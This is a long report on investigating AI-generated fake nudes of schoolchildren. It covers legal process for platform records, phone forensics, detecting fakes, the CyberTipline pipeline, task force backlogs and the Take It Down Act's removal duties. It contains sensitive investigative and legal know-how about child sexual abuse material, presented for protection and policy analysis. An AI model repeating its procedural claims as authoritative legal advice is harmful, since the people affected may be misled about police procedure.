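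**Consent** is the fastest way to get evidence from a phone. A girl who received the picture can unlock her phone and show a detective the message, the sender's account and the time. Parents can often agree to a search of a young child's phone, but a court may not accept their consent if the phone belongs to a 16-year-old who refuses, so a careful detective gets a warrant as well. Consent does not work as well with companies. Snap does not hand over data because a user agrees to it, according to Snap's *Information for Law Enforcement*, but users can download their own records, and a willing student could do that with a detective watching.

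Police can send a **preservation request** on the first day, before they know whether a crime occurred. The Act then requires the company to keep the records it already has for 90 days, and police can extend this once for another 90. Snap's sample letter is a few sentences long and must be on department letterhead, signed and dated by the officer. The company copies what is in the account at that moment, so the copy remains even if the student later deletes everything, but it does not include later messages. Meta's *Information for law enforcement authorities* explains that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps nothing for police unless a valid request arrives before the user deletes the content. Neither company accepts these requests from schools, which is another reason for a principal to call the police at once.

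Orin Kerr, a law professor, has argued that copying a whole account at an officer's request is a seizure, for which the Fourth Amendment would normally require a judge's approval. A federal appeals court covering the western states rejected that argument in 2022, reasoning that the user could still use the account. In a school case, the copying does little harm to the student, since nobody at the police department sees the copy unless a judge later approves. A detective's request to preserve thirty students' accounts based on a rumour would be harder to defend.

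A **subpoena** identifies the person behind an account, which is useful when the pictures were sent under a false name. It can also show payment details, and Meta lists credit card information among the records it will release under a subpoena. A **court order** adds records of when messages were sent and to whom. If a boy says he showed the picture to one friend, logs showing that he sent fourteen pictures to nine people in ten minutes contradict him, even though nobody can see the pictures themselves.

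Police need a **search warrant** to get the pictures themselves. The Act requires one for messages up to 180 days old, according to govinfo's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, and the large companies insist on one for older messages too. The Council Rock parents said a "subpoena" produced images, but they probably meant a warrant, because Snap's rules would have limited police with only a subpoena to account details. Even with a warrant, police cannot get the text or pictures in an encrypted Messenger chat from Meta, though it can supply logs, so they have to find a phone used in the chat.

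Small errors can delay an investigation by days. Snap needs the account's exact username and cannot search for the display name that friends see, so the first note a teacher writes should include the username. Snap normally tells users when police ask for their records and lets them challenge the request in court. Snap may skip this notice in child exploitation cases, but the detective should say that the case involves child exploitation and give the facts, or obtain an order forbidding notice. Snap and Meta both prefer requests through online portals that require an official email address, so a department can set up its accounts before it has a case.

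The Act sets no deadline for companies to respond. A warrant may set one, and so do some state laws. California, for example, normally allows five business days for warrants from its courts. Snap and Meta promise no particular time, though both warn that requests by post take longer. A detective also needs time to write the application and find a judge, so a small department should generally expect the process to take weeks. In an emergency, companies can act much faster and may disclose records without a warrant, but only if they believe someone faces imminent death or serious injury. A fake nude does not meet that test by itself, although a victim's threat of suicide might.

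Most requests produce some data. In the second half of 2025, Snap received 15,104 search warrants from US authorities and supplied some data for 86% of them, according to Snap's *Government Requests and Intellectual Property Takedown Notices*. It also received 5,347 subpoenas and supplied some data for about the same share. "Some data" may mean one email address, so the figure overstates how often police get the picture they wanted. The figure also counts a request as a failure if police corrected an error and received the data after Snap had published its figures. The Radnor department could not have known beforehand whether a request would work, but a success rate of about six in seven is high enough to justify the paperwork.

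### What the two cases can and cannot show

If the parents are right about both investigations, police found images in the district that waited five days to call them, but none in the district that says it called the same day. A prompt call is therefore not enough if police then only question the suspect and search his phone. The Council Rock case also suggests that company records can reveal participants whom students did not name.

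To get a warrant for the boy's account, the Radnor police had to give a judge probable cause to believe that it held evidence of a crime, and they may not have had it. The girls had not seen the videos, and a video of someone dancing in a bikini, if that was all there was, would probably not be CSAM. But police did not need probable cause to ask Snap and the app's maker to preserve the boy's records, or to subpoena the account and payment details. A preservation request on 3 December would have held the records until early March, well after the investigation closed on 16 January. In the six weeks before it closed, detectives could have interviewed the boys who said they had seen the videos and then decided whether they had enough for a warrant. In *Mom, they think I'm lying* (O'Halloran, 2026), parents said that families had repeatedly raised concerns about evidence and investigative steps.

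Nobody knows what such requests would have found. Movely may have kept no videos, and the boy may never have saved any on Snapchat. Apple's records would probably have shown when he subscribed and what he paid, but not what videos he made. His parents already knew about the payments and could probably have shown detectives the same information on a card statement.

Two cases cannot establish how often a warrant succeeds or how much difference a five-day delay makes. They involved different apps, different departments and students who may have saved more in one case than in the other. Both became public because angry parents spoke out, and the juvenile court records that might confirm or correct their accounts are closed. At most, the cases suggest that police should preserve records before judging the strength of a case, because records deleted in the meantime may be impossible to recover.

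### Phones, laboratories and companies abroad

After police obtain a phone, they still have to unlock it and copy its contents. Commercial tools for this can cost a department tens of thousands of dollars a year, and officers need training to use them and to explain the results in court. A department with nine officers and one such phone a month will rarely buy the tools. It sends the phone to a county or state laboratory, to one of the regional laboratories that the FBI runs with local agencies, or to its ICAC task force. The Secret Service also trains local officers in this work at an institute in Alabama and gives many of them equipment.

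Laboratories often have queues of months, and they sensibly examine phones from murders and from children still at risk of abuse before a phone that holds fake pictures of classmates. Waiting can also make the phone harder to open. Since late 2024, iPhones have restarted themselves after about three days without being unlocked, and the examiner's tools can extract much less from a phone after it restarts. An officer should therefore ask for the passcode when collecting a phone, since the student and his parents may be willing to give it. If they refuse, the officer should call the laboratory that day instead of sealing the phone in an evidence bag. Police may hold a phone while they apply for a warrant, provided they apply promptly.

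In the Lancaster case, about four months passed between the seizure of the first boy's phone and the charges. In Council Rock, about as much time passed between the school's call and the first public report of a charge. Girls share corridors with the suspect during that time, so the school cannot wait for laboratory results before it separates them.

An app's maker may be in another country, where an American subpoena or warrant often has no force. Police then usually have to go through the US Justice Department to ask the foreign government for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty. Snap's rules for foreign police suggest how slow this is. They allow Snap to hold records for up to a year during the treaty process, and to add another six months. Few county prosecutors would start that process for a juvenile case likely to end in probation.

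When a foreign company runs the app, detectives can often get records from other companies. Apple and Google are US companies, and they know who bought an app from their stores and who sells it. If the tool is a website, the company that processes its payments may have records too. The Lancaster boys opened several email accounts to keep using their app, and each sign-up left a record with an email provider. These records can show that a student used a nudify app on a particular evening but not whose picture he uploaded, so police still need a copy of the fake from somebody's phone or account.

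Suspects may also live far from the school. In November 2026 the FBI linked a Connecticut man to altered photos of students from the Penn-Trafford district, near Pittsburgh. He is accused of taking the originals from a local school's social media, according to WPXI's *Man accused of taking photos from local school's social media* (2026). Town police who assumed a classmate was responsible could have spent weeks interviewing students. If a subpoena for an unfamiliar account leads to another state, the ICAC task force or the FBI should take over the out-of-state work.

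### Records held by AI companies

An AI company's records could be better evidence than anything on a phone. If the company keeps what users upload and generate, one account may hold the original photo, the instruction, the fake and when the user made it. The larger companies generally treat these records as private content and ask police for a warrant. Lawyers can argue over whether the Stored Communications Act covers a service that makes pictures for one user and carries no messages. A detective avoids most of that argument by getting a warrant, which meets the Act's strictest standard.

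The available figures mostly cover what AI companies send to police, rather than what police request from them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Rijo notes that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether this was an increase. OpenAI chose to make these referrals, and the figure doesn't show how often detectives requested or received user records. The same limit applies to the 70,000 reports that xAI says it sent to NCMEC in 2026.

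A useful count of police requests would, like Snap's, give the type of legal demand, the number of accounts and the share of requests that produced data. It would cover the makers of small nudify apps as well as the large companies. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes a meeting where the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and human rights groups, discussed government demands on AI companies. Until such counts exist, detectives can't reliably estimate how likely a nudify app's maker is to respond. The safest plan is to send the preservation request anyway and keep looking for evidence on the phones.

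### Proving that an image is fake

Investigators may have to establish whether a picture is fake. The girl in it may want her parents and classmates to know that she never posed for it. Some offences apply only to fakes, and others only to real images. The suspect may also claim that a fake is a genuine picture she sent him, or that a genuine picture is a fake.

Hany Farid, who specialises in detecting manipulated images, told WBUR (2025) that people can no longer reliably tell fake still images from real ones. Such judgements went badly wrong in an early case in Bucks County. In March 2021 prosecutors there charged Raffaela Spone with harassment, alleging that she had sent coaches fake photos and videos of her daughter's cheerleading rivals (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). Several experts then said that the best-known video, which showed a girl vaping, was too intricate to be a deepfake,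 according to Gizmodo, though the girl insisted it was one. The experts reasoned that no tool available at the time could have made such a video, an argument that would not work now.

Detection software looks for statistical traces that image generators leave behind. A detector trained on the output of some generators often does poorly on others, which *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) identifies as the field's central problem. Compressing or resizing a picture, as messaging apps do, also alters the traces. The review recommends combining software with other evidence, including records of where a file came from.

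A rough example shows why an officer should not rely on the software's answer. Suppose a police force receives 100 disputed pictures, of which 67 are real and 33 are fake, roughly the ratio in which students in CDT's 2024 survey had heard of each. Suppose the software wrongly flags 5% of the real ones and catches only 60% of the fakes, because the app that made them is new to it. It would then label about 77 pictures real, and 13 of them would be fakes. If an officer passed on those results, about one in six of the girls told that their picture was real would be misinformed.

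Courts may not accept the results of detection software. Pennsylvania's courts admit novel scientific evidence only if experts in the field generally accept the method, and a defence lawyer could quote those experts' doubts about whether detectors work on material unlike their training data. School staff should never try the software, because uploading a sexual picture of a child to a detection website sends CSAM to the site's operator.

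Matching the fake to its source photo is often stronger evidence than a detector result. Many nudify tools redraw the clothed parts of a photo and leave the rest unchanged, so details such as the face, loose strands of hair and shadows are the same in both pictures. An examiner can lay one over the other, and a judge can see the match without understanding how a detector works. Two separate photos of a moving person almost never line up that closely. In Lancaster, where the boys took photos mainly from Instagram, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General defined the results as "morphed" images, meaning ones that combine a picture of a child with a virtual or adult image showing nudity or sexual activity. A matching original is direct evidence that a child's picture was used in this way.

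The original photo also helps with the federal CSAM charge. Prosecutors must show that an altered image depicts an "identifiable minor", a real person whom others can recognise by her face or another feature. She must have been under 18 either when the fake was made or in the original photo. A dated original shows how old she was in it. It may also narrow the list of suspects, unless it came from somewhere public such as the school's website. In Westfield, one girl's Instagram account was private, so only people she had accepted could have copied photos from it.

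Detectives usually need the girl's help to find the original photo behind a deepfake, but they can crop the fake to her face and the background before asking her when and where the photo was taken. In an AFP news story carried by Fortune (2025), a Lancaster mother described going with other parents to a detective's office to look through a pile of printed deepfakes about 18 inches tall, some of which showed her own daughter. Cropped pictures might have spared her from seeing most of that material.

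Matching a fake picture to the original photo is harder when a tool has pasted a face onto another body, because there is much less to compare. An examiner may still find the adult picture or video that supplied the body. In an animated video, the first frame is the best one to compare, because many tools start from the uploaded photo. A match shows which photo somebody altered, but police still need the phone or account records to show who did it. If investigators find no match, the picture may be real, or the original may be on a phone nobody has checked.

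Radnor police did not have the video, so they had nothing to match. In such a case, the evidence has to come from witnesses who saw the video, the suspect's statements, his messages and the payment. Detectives can collect most of this without a laboratory, but they need to do it in the first few days, before friends agree on a story. The morning after the rumours began, one of the Radnor girls texted her mother that the boys were "now saying that they didn't see anything, but they did".

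## How tips reach local police, and why they pile up

In most of the cases described so far, a student, a parent or a school told the police about a fake. Police also learn of possible crimes from technology companies, which must report child sexual exploitation they become aware of to NCMEC's CyberTipline. A tip passes through a company, NCMEC and usually an ICAC task force before it reaches a town detective, and it can be delayed or lose detail at each stage.

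### One report, step by step

Suppose a 15-year-old boy in a town with nine police officers uploads a classmate's photo to an AI image service and asks for a nude version. Before the company can report the image, it has to notice it, and federal law does not require it to look. Many companies compare uploads with hashes, which are codes that identify copies of a known file. NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Hashes can identify old images that are still circulating, but the boy's picture is new, so it has no match. The company will find it only if its software flags the picture or the request as suspicious, or if somebody complains.

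More than 2,000 companies have registered to make reports, but just over 300 made any in 2025, and five of them filed more than three-quarters of the total. Operators of nudify apps are unlikely to file many, because they sell what they would have to report.

A company that does report decides what to include. Shehan (2026), in *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, told a Senate subcommittee on NCMEC's behalf that the law requires a report but doesn't require the information in it to be timely, substantive or consistent. A useful report on the boy would contain both pictures, his request, his email address and his IP address, which identifies his internet connection and usually suggests a rough location. The company must also keep a copy of what it reported for a year, up from 90 days before the REPORT Act, a 2024 federal law.

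NCMEC's software checks the files against ones its staff have already labelled, which spares analysts from viewing the same abuse again. Staff label new files with the type of content and the child's estimated age. NCMEC then works out where the offence probably happened and puts the report in one of two categories. A *referral* contains enough for police to act on, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. An *informational* report contains too little, or concerns a viral image that companies have reported many times. In 2025 NCMEC classed 18.8 million reports as referrals and 4.5 million as informational. The total is two million more than the number of reports it received, probably because it can send one report to several jurisdictions. It also escalated 53,000 reports as urgent, but these would seldom include reports of fake nudes.

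If the image service sent the pictures and the IP address, the boy's report would go as a referral to the ICAC task force for his area. According to an account by Oregon's Department of Justice, presented in *Internet Crimes Against Children* (Robbins, 2025), task force staff check whether the tip describes a crime, try to locate the suspect, and then investigate the tip themselves or refer it to an affiliate agency. An IP address usually leads police to an internet provider, whose records identify a household. Police still have to find out who in the house was using the account.

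A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that police in nine western states, including the task forces there, must get a warrant before viewing images that only a company's automated system has flagged. Courts in other regions have disagreed. In *Online Exploitation of Children* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, Oregon officials said they had sometimes spent hours on a tip and then been unable to prosecute because the investigation had not followed the ruling.

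Utah's task force has 96 affiliate agencies and more than 230 officers, an average of two or three per agency, according to Fox 13's *Utah received more than 11,000 child sex abuse tips in 2025* (2026). About 5,400 agencies belong to the national network, including prosecutors and federal offices. That is fewer than half the number of local police departments, so most departments are not members. If the police department in the boy's town is not a member, an investigator from the task force or another agency has to take the case.

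Victims and other members of the public can also report directly to the CyberTipline. They filed 170,000 reports in 2025, including more than 5,700 from victims. A direct report is most useful when the suspect is a stranger who may live in another state.

### What the 2025 totals count

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. About 77% concerned users outside the United States, 9% concerned users inside it, and 14% had no known origin. NCMEC could match 1.9 million reports to a particular state. It sent federal agencies another 153,000 that it could place in the United States but not in a particular state. If the 1.9 million were divided equally among the 61 task forces, each would receive about 31,000 reports a year, or 85 a day.

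That average overstates the number of separate cases. A man who shares abuse images on several services can generate many reports that belong in one investigation. Other reports describe nothing illegal, or concern a suspect who lives elsewhere. Historically, 10% to 25% of Oregon's tips led to a separate investigation, and the department says other task forces have reported similar rates. At those rates, 31,000 reports would lead to about 3,000 to 8,000 investigations.

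The national total also changes for reasons unrelated to crime. It fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Yiota Souras of NCMEC told a House committee that NCMEC had expected a fall because Meta had begun to "bundle" reports about a single viral event. One bundled report can name many users, so bundling may cause the total to understate the work. NCMEC warns in *Data Insights* against treating its totals as the number of children abused or of cases that police opened.

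Such changes can't fully explain the growth in local tips over a decade. In October 2013 Georgia's task force handled about 180 tips a month, which its staff found very taxing, according to Police Chief Magazine's *Protecting Children in the Digital Age*. The state was receiving 21,000 a year by 2021 and later more than 32,000, about 15 times the 2013 rate. Investigators there now often can't pursue cases they would once have taken up routinely. Some of the increase comes from better detection by companies, so the rise in tips doesn't mean that abuse has grown fifteenfold, but investigators still have to read them.

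South Florida's growth was similar. Agencies in its task force made 532 arrests in 2025 (Moolten, 2026, *Fla. LE agencies awarded $500K in federal funding*), and New Jersey's made 404 (Office of Congresswoman Watson Coleman, 2026, *Congresswoman Watson Coleman, AG Davenport, Superintendent Hengemuhle, announce record Federal funding*).

| Task force | Earlier tips per year | Latest tips per year |
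|---|---|---|
| Georgia | About 2,200 (2013 rate) | Over 32,000 |
| South Florida | Just over 2,000 (2017) | Over 25,000 (2025) |
| Oregon | 3,783 (2020) | 10,372 (2024) |
| Utah | Not given | Over 11,000 (2025) |
| New Jersey | Not given | 35,476 (2025) |

The 1.9 million reports nationwide amount to more than five per 1,000 residents, but none of these task forces received more than about four per 1,000. Larger states may receive more, and the figures cover different years. But many of the reports that NCMEC matches to a state may also never enter a task force's working queue, perhaps because they are only informational. If so, the typical workload is below 31,000 reports.

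South Florida and New Jersey made one or two arrests for every hundred tips. This ratio is a poor measure of success, since arrests also come from undercover work and one arrest can resolve many tips. Broward County's sheriff, Gregory Tony, asked about his own department's results, "what did we miss, what did we not get"?

GAO found in 2022 that the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, the main federal agencies on these cases, had more tips but no more staff to handle them. Officials at both agencies and on the task forces said that many tips were not actionable. Investigators spent less time on proactive work, in which they search chat rooms and file-sharing networks for offenders. Proactive work lets them choose the most dangerous suspects, so time spent on useless tips can keep them from pursuing those suspects. GAO interviewed only two task forces, Oregon's and Louisiana's, but it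 read half-yearly reports from all 61, and South Florida's task force also reported having less time for proactive work.

With a queue this long, investigators have to choose which tips to pursue first. Until Congress rewrote the provision in 2025, federal law directed task forces to give priority to leads that might identify or rescue a child, according to CustomsMobile. A detective with one tip about a father abusing his daughter and another about a boy who made a fake of a classmate will rightly start with the father.

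### Reports linked to generative AI

NCMEC counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the last increase came from Amazon AI Services, which filed more than 1.1 million reports in 2025 after scanning AI training data. Those reports contained no usable information about offenders or victims. When Amazon had people check them, it found that 99.6% were false positives and confirmed CSAM in 4,376, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). The 4,376 confirmed reports were not evidence that anyone had used AI to make an image, since Amazon was checking material from the public web. Amazon has since retracted the false reports.

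The mistake probably had very little effect on local police, but it did distort the public picture. The reports had no location, so NCMEC could not send them to a particular task force and they went to federal agencies. In *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025), NCMEC announced that AI-linked reports had risen from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. Everyone except Amazon together filed just over 400,000 in all of 2025, so the half-year figure almost certainly included many of Amazon's reports.

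NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides the reports that did not come from Amazon as follows.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Using AI on a CSAM file, with no text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Trying to make AI-generated CSAM from an uploaded file and a prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Making or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
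| Other uses, such as sexual chats | Over 3,000 |
| An AI link, but too little detail to say what it was | Over 200,000 |

The first three rows add up to the 182,000 reports that NCMEC describes as people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM. Four-fifths of them are in the first row, where a user gave an AI tool an existing abuse file without typing a request. Such a report doesn't show that the user produced anything new, though he may well be dangerous. About half of all the reports in the table contain too little information for NCMEC to tell how anyone used AI.

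None of these categories separates out fakes of classmates. NCMEC says it is tracking cases in which students use nudify apps, but its annual report gives no number. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC for yearly counts of reports sent to Georgia police, including those linked to AI and to schools. Those counts would show how often school cases reach police through the national system, which no published data show now.

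NCMEC released half-year totals in 2025 but had released none for 2026 by October, when the newest data listed in its *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* covered 2025. Some companies have given partial figures for 2026. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*, xAI had filed more than 127,000 reports that year by June, nearly as many as in all of 2025, and Snapchat had filed more than 200,000. The xAI figure is well above the 70,000 cited in the Minnesota lawsuit, but the two may cover different periods or products.

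The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, also found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). The totals were 6,310 and 4,512, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The charity's analysts confirm each image, so their count is more reliable than a count of automated reports, but also much smaller.

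When NCMEC publishes its 2026 total, comparisons with 2025 will need care because the legal exemption that let companies scan for CSAM in the European Union expired on 3 April. The EU announced its return only in late July. An earlier lapse cut reports about EU countries by about 58%. A lower world total in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that American police received fewer tips.

### Reports that do not say where

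More than a tenth of company reports in 2025 had too little information for NCMEC to determine where the offence happened, and perhaps half of those were false reports from Amazon. NCMEC named 12 companies that each made at least 100 reports, most of them without adequate location information: Amazon AI Services, Box, Character Technologies, Grindr, Invoke AI, Lightspeed Systems, Padlet, Redgifs, Streamable, Wizz, xAI and Zoom.

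Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, had released a slightly different NCMEC list in April 2026 that included the Internet Archive and gave the share of each company's reports with a usable location. The figures below come from the committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

| Company | Reports in 2025 | Share with a usable location |
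|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | 0% |
| Grindr | 111,000 | 4% |
| Invoke AI | 2,838 | 0% |
| Streamable | 1,596 | 39% |
| Lightspeed Systems | 1,549 | 0% |
| Box | 1,131 | 12% |
| Redgifs | 1,042 | 0% |
| Internet Archive | 820 | 17% |
| Zoom | 768 | 45% |

Lightspeed matters more to schools than its place in the table suggests, because it sells them software that filters and monitors what students do online. The company knows which district each customer is, yet none of its reports included the information NCMEC needed to decide where to send them. A principal whose monitoring software flags a sexual image of a student can't assume that the vendor's report will reach the local police.

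xAI's reports show that a company can fix the problem quickly. Police could not act on more than 90% of them at first, because they said too little about the user. NCMEC staff visited the company in 2025, then took the matter to its sister company X Corp., and xAI resubmitted all its past reports with locations and other details. NCMEC noted in its annual report that Amazon, Grindr and xAI had all improved significantly in the early months of 2026. In August it told Grassley that all eight companies he had questioned, which also included Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Discord and Roblox, had taken "substantive measures". Grassley's office credits his inquiry. It began only in April, so it can't explain xAI's corrections the year before, but it may well have hurried the others. NCMEC has not yet published new percentages that would show how far the reports have improved.

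Police may be unable to act on a tip even when it includes a location. They said they could not act on more than 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on. Officers may comment more often on bad tips than on good ones, so the share among all Snapchat reports could be lower. Snapchat has since promised to include more chat history and to note when both people are minors, which would help a detective see that a report concerns two classmates.

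Some companies also send too much. State officials at a trial in New Mexico described many of Meta's tips as "trash", according to *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026). Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed the federal reporting law. He has a point, since the law fines companies for failing to report but not for reporting too much. But NCMEC says Meta also reported violent content unrelated to child exploitation, which no law required. Meta (2026) told Grassley that it was disappointed by NCMEC's description of its reporting. In a deposition covered by MLex, an NCMEC official described a "severe decline" in the quality and quantity of reports in 2024 and said that improvements had sometimes taken an extremely long time.

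### Why platforms rarely mark an image as AI-generated

Since October 2023 the CyberTipline form has let companies flag a file as AI-generated. By the end of 2025 they had flagged just over 11,000 images and videos. NCMEC's staff had identified more than 158,000, about 14 times as many.

Companies have little reason to use the flag. The law requires the same report for a real image and an AI-generated one of a real child, and it doesn't require a label. Stanford's researchers found in 2025 that platforms generally left NCMEC and the police to determine whether an image was AI-generated. A moderator who handles hundreds of files a day can seldom tell by looking, and detection software is unreliable. A cautious company can reasonably leave a file unlabeled when unsure, because an officer may set aside a photo of a real child that is wrongly labeled as AI-generated.

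An AI company has a record of each request to its system and the picture it produced, so it could flag those pictures as AI-generated with near certainty. xAI now includes the prompt in its reports where there is one, which gives an investigator more information than a ticked box. Social media platforms can't do the same for a picture that a student made elsewhere and uploaded.

When an image arrives without a label saying whether it is AI-generated, investigators may spend days trying to identify and rescue a child who does not exist. They may also wrongly assume that an image is wholly invented and overlook a girl whose yearbook photo somebody altered. For a school case, the most useful label would say that the image is a fake of a real person, since the detective could then look for the original photo. A label that says only "AI-generated" covers both invented children and altered photos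 of real ones, so a hurried analyst may give the girl's case a low priority.

### Oregon adds 14 people

In 2024 Oregon's legislature paid to expand its task force from five members to 19, adding nine investigators (including a manager), two research analysts, two legal assistants and a prosecutor. The expansion was budgeted at $2.7 million for the first two-year period, when the jobs started partway through. The cost rises to $4.8 million for 2025–27, or about $170,000 a year for each new position.

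At the beginning of 2024, a tip waited 58 days on average before anyone on the task force read it. The first analyst started in June, and the wait fell to 31 days. After the second started in November, the task force reviewed every tip within a day. In February 2025, the department told legislators that it had eliminated a years-long backlog.

The staffing explanation is convincing because the wait fell when each of the two analysts started, and two people could plausibly read the 40 or so tips still arriving each working day. But the backlog that ended was a queue of unread tips, and the department gave no figure for how long a case then waits for an investigator, a search warrant or a phone examination.

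The department and the legislature's analysts describe a 24% increase in statewide investigations, but the underlying figures show a rise of 24 percentage points. The task force and its affiliates opened investigations in 23% of assigned cases in 2023 and 47% in 2024. If assigned cases also rose by 45%, as the department's figure for referrals suggests, the number of investigations nearly tripled.

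The department says most of that increase followed the new hires, but its own figures suggest that most of it came before they could have had much effect. The share of referred tips investigated was already 42% between January and July 2024, up 19 points, when few of the new staff could have been at work. It rose about ten more points, to 52%, in the rest of the year. Some of the earlier rise may reflect better records, since the department says it added staff partly to keep track of what affiliates did with their cases.

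Growth in tips also slowed, from 49% in 2022 and 38% in 2023 to 4% in 2024. NCMEC had introduced filtering software in 2023 to make each CSAM tip more likely to lead to evidence of a crime, and Oregon's CSAM tips fell by 12% the following year. Tips about adults enticing children online more than quadrupled, from 409 to 1,886, in the year the REPORT Act made companies report that crime. The new staff therefore arrived when tips were growing more slowly and the average tip was improving. If tips had kept growing by 38% a year, two analysts might have struggled to keep the wait to a day.

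Arrests rose by more than 50% in the second half of 2024, though the department did not give the starting number. It counted two children rescued from continuing abuse before July and 19 after. Rescues matter most, but a single investigation can rescue several children, so six months is a short period for judging a trend. New Jersey's arrests rose by 54% in 2025, and officials there did not attribute the increase to a comparable expansion. Oregon's results are good evidence that a few analysts can clear a queue of unread tips within months, but they are at best suggestive about how many more offenders the other twelve people caught.

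### Who pays for the task forces

The Justice Department gives the task forces grants and training, while states and local agencies pay many of the officers. Members of Congress sometimes add money for a particular task force. South Florida received $535,000 in March 2026 for forensic software, a better forensic van and investigative tools, and New Jersey received $675,000 in August for hardware and software licences. At Oregon's costs, South Florida's money would employ three people for a year. Equipment helps with locked phones and long laboratory queues, but people still have to read the tips, and paying their salaries from a one-off grant is risky.

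National planning has been erratic. A 2008 law requires the Justice Department to issue a strategy against child exploitation every two years. By 2022 the department had issued two, in 2010 and 2016, and nine temporary officials had held the job of coordinating the strategy. The department appointed a permanent coordinator and published a third strategy in 2023, but GAO found that it did not fully include nine of the 19 elements the law requires, such as measurable targets. The department planned to publish the next strategy by June 2025 but was still working on it that month.

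Florida has tried to make state money more predictable. The Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2026-96* (2026), in force since July, creates a funding programme that splits 80% of its money equally among the state's ICAC task forces and gives the rest to the state police agency. Equal shares are simple but ignore caseload, so South Florida, with 25,000 tips, gets no more than the other task forces. The law also widens an existing grant for sting operations so that affiliate agencies can spend it on overtime, training, computers and forensic software. For a department with nine officers, overtime for one trained detective may be the most useful of these. The law sets no amount for either programme, so the legislature will decide each year whether the department gets anything.

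## Getting images removed

A girl shown in a fake nude can ask a website to remove it before the police find out who made it. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required most platforms that carry users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. NCMEC runs a free service, also called Take It Down but separate from the Act, that gives companies hashes so they can recognise copies of an image a victim has identified. NCMEC staff also ask companies that host sexual images of children to remove particular files. These measures don't remove copies saved on a classmate's phone, which only the classmate, his parents or the police can deal with.

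### The 48-hour duty

The duty covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly let people post their own content, including messages, videos and games. It also covers any site that publishes NCII as a regular part of its business. The Act excludes broadband providers, email, and sites that mostly choose their own content and let readers comment on it, as a newspaper does. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan read the definition as applying to each service separately, so a company whose main business is something else may have the duty for one forum it runs. The duty doesn't cover a fake that a student emails to friends. It probably doesn't cover one on a school's internal messaging system either, but the school can remove that itself once the police agree.

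The Act requires platforms to remove an image only if it shows nudity or sexual conduct. Bikini and lingerie pictures don't meet the definition, as Pfefferkorn points out in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*. If the Radnor boy's videos showed girls dancing in thong bikinis, as he told police, the Act would not have required any platform to remove them, though a platform might still have done so under its own rules.

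A valid request is in writing and has four parts:

- a signature, which can be electronic
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a short statement that the person in it believes, in good faith, that it is there without her consent
- contact details

She does not need a police report or an account on the platform, and she does not have to know who made the image.

The person in the picture can file a removal request, and so can an "authorized person" acting for them, though the Act does not define that phrase. A parent of a 15-year-old almost certainly qualifies. A principal needs the family's permission to file and should get it in writing. It is usually better for the student and a parent to fill in the form with a counsellor present, because the platform will send its replies to whoever signed.

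Within the 48 hours, the platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the Act, tells platforms in its guidance that victims do not have to report duplicates. Orrick considers parts of the duty to find copies still uncertain. A platform can argue that a copy is not identical if someone has cropped it or written a caption across it, so a family should report every altered version it knows of.

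A platform that breaks the rule faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If ten girls sent valid requests and a company ignored them all, the penalties could exceed half a million dollars. But only the FTC can bring the case, because the Act gives victims no right to sue a platform for failing to remove an image.

### Enforcement so far

In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Discord, Meta, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of the duty. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can complain about a platform that has not removed an image in time or offers no way to request removal.

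The next day the FTC warned 12 companies that offer nudify tools. Its staff wrote that they had reason to believe each site was a covered platform and had no removal process, and asked the companies to contact them within 48 hours. The letters were not formal findings. A nudify site that displays users' pictures in a public gallery fits the Act's definition fairly well, but one that returns a picture only to the customer who requested it has a better argument that it has published nothing. Even a site that complied would only have to delete the images people asked it to remove, and its customers could keep making new ones.

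By early December 2026, the FTC did not appear to have announced any case under the removal duty or published a count of complaints. The duty had been in force for less than seven months, a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of announced cases is weak evidence that platforms are complying. Prosecutors have moved faster on the Act's separate criminal offence. Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a judge sentenced James Strahler to 15 years for crimes involving threats of violence and both real and AI-generated images.

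Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a review of 16 platforms in the week before the deadline. All but Apple's App Store had some way to report a sexual deepfake, but it was not always easy to find. Bluesky listed the option under "Adult content" and offered it only to people with an account, and Snapchat's in-app menus had no option specific to deepfakes. In search results, advertisements for paid removal services sometimes appeared above the free forms.

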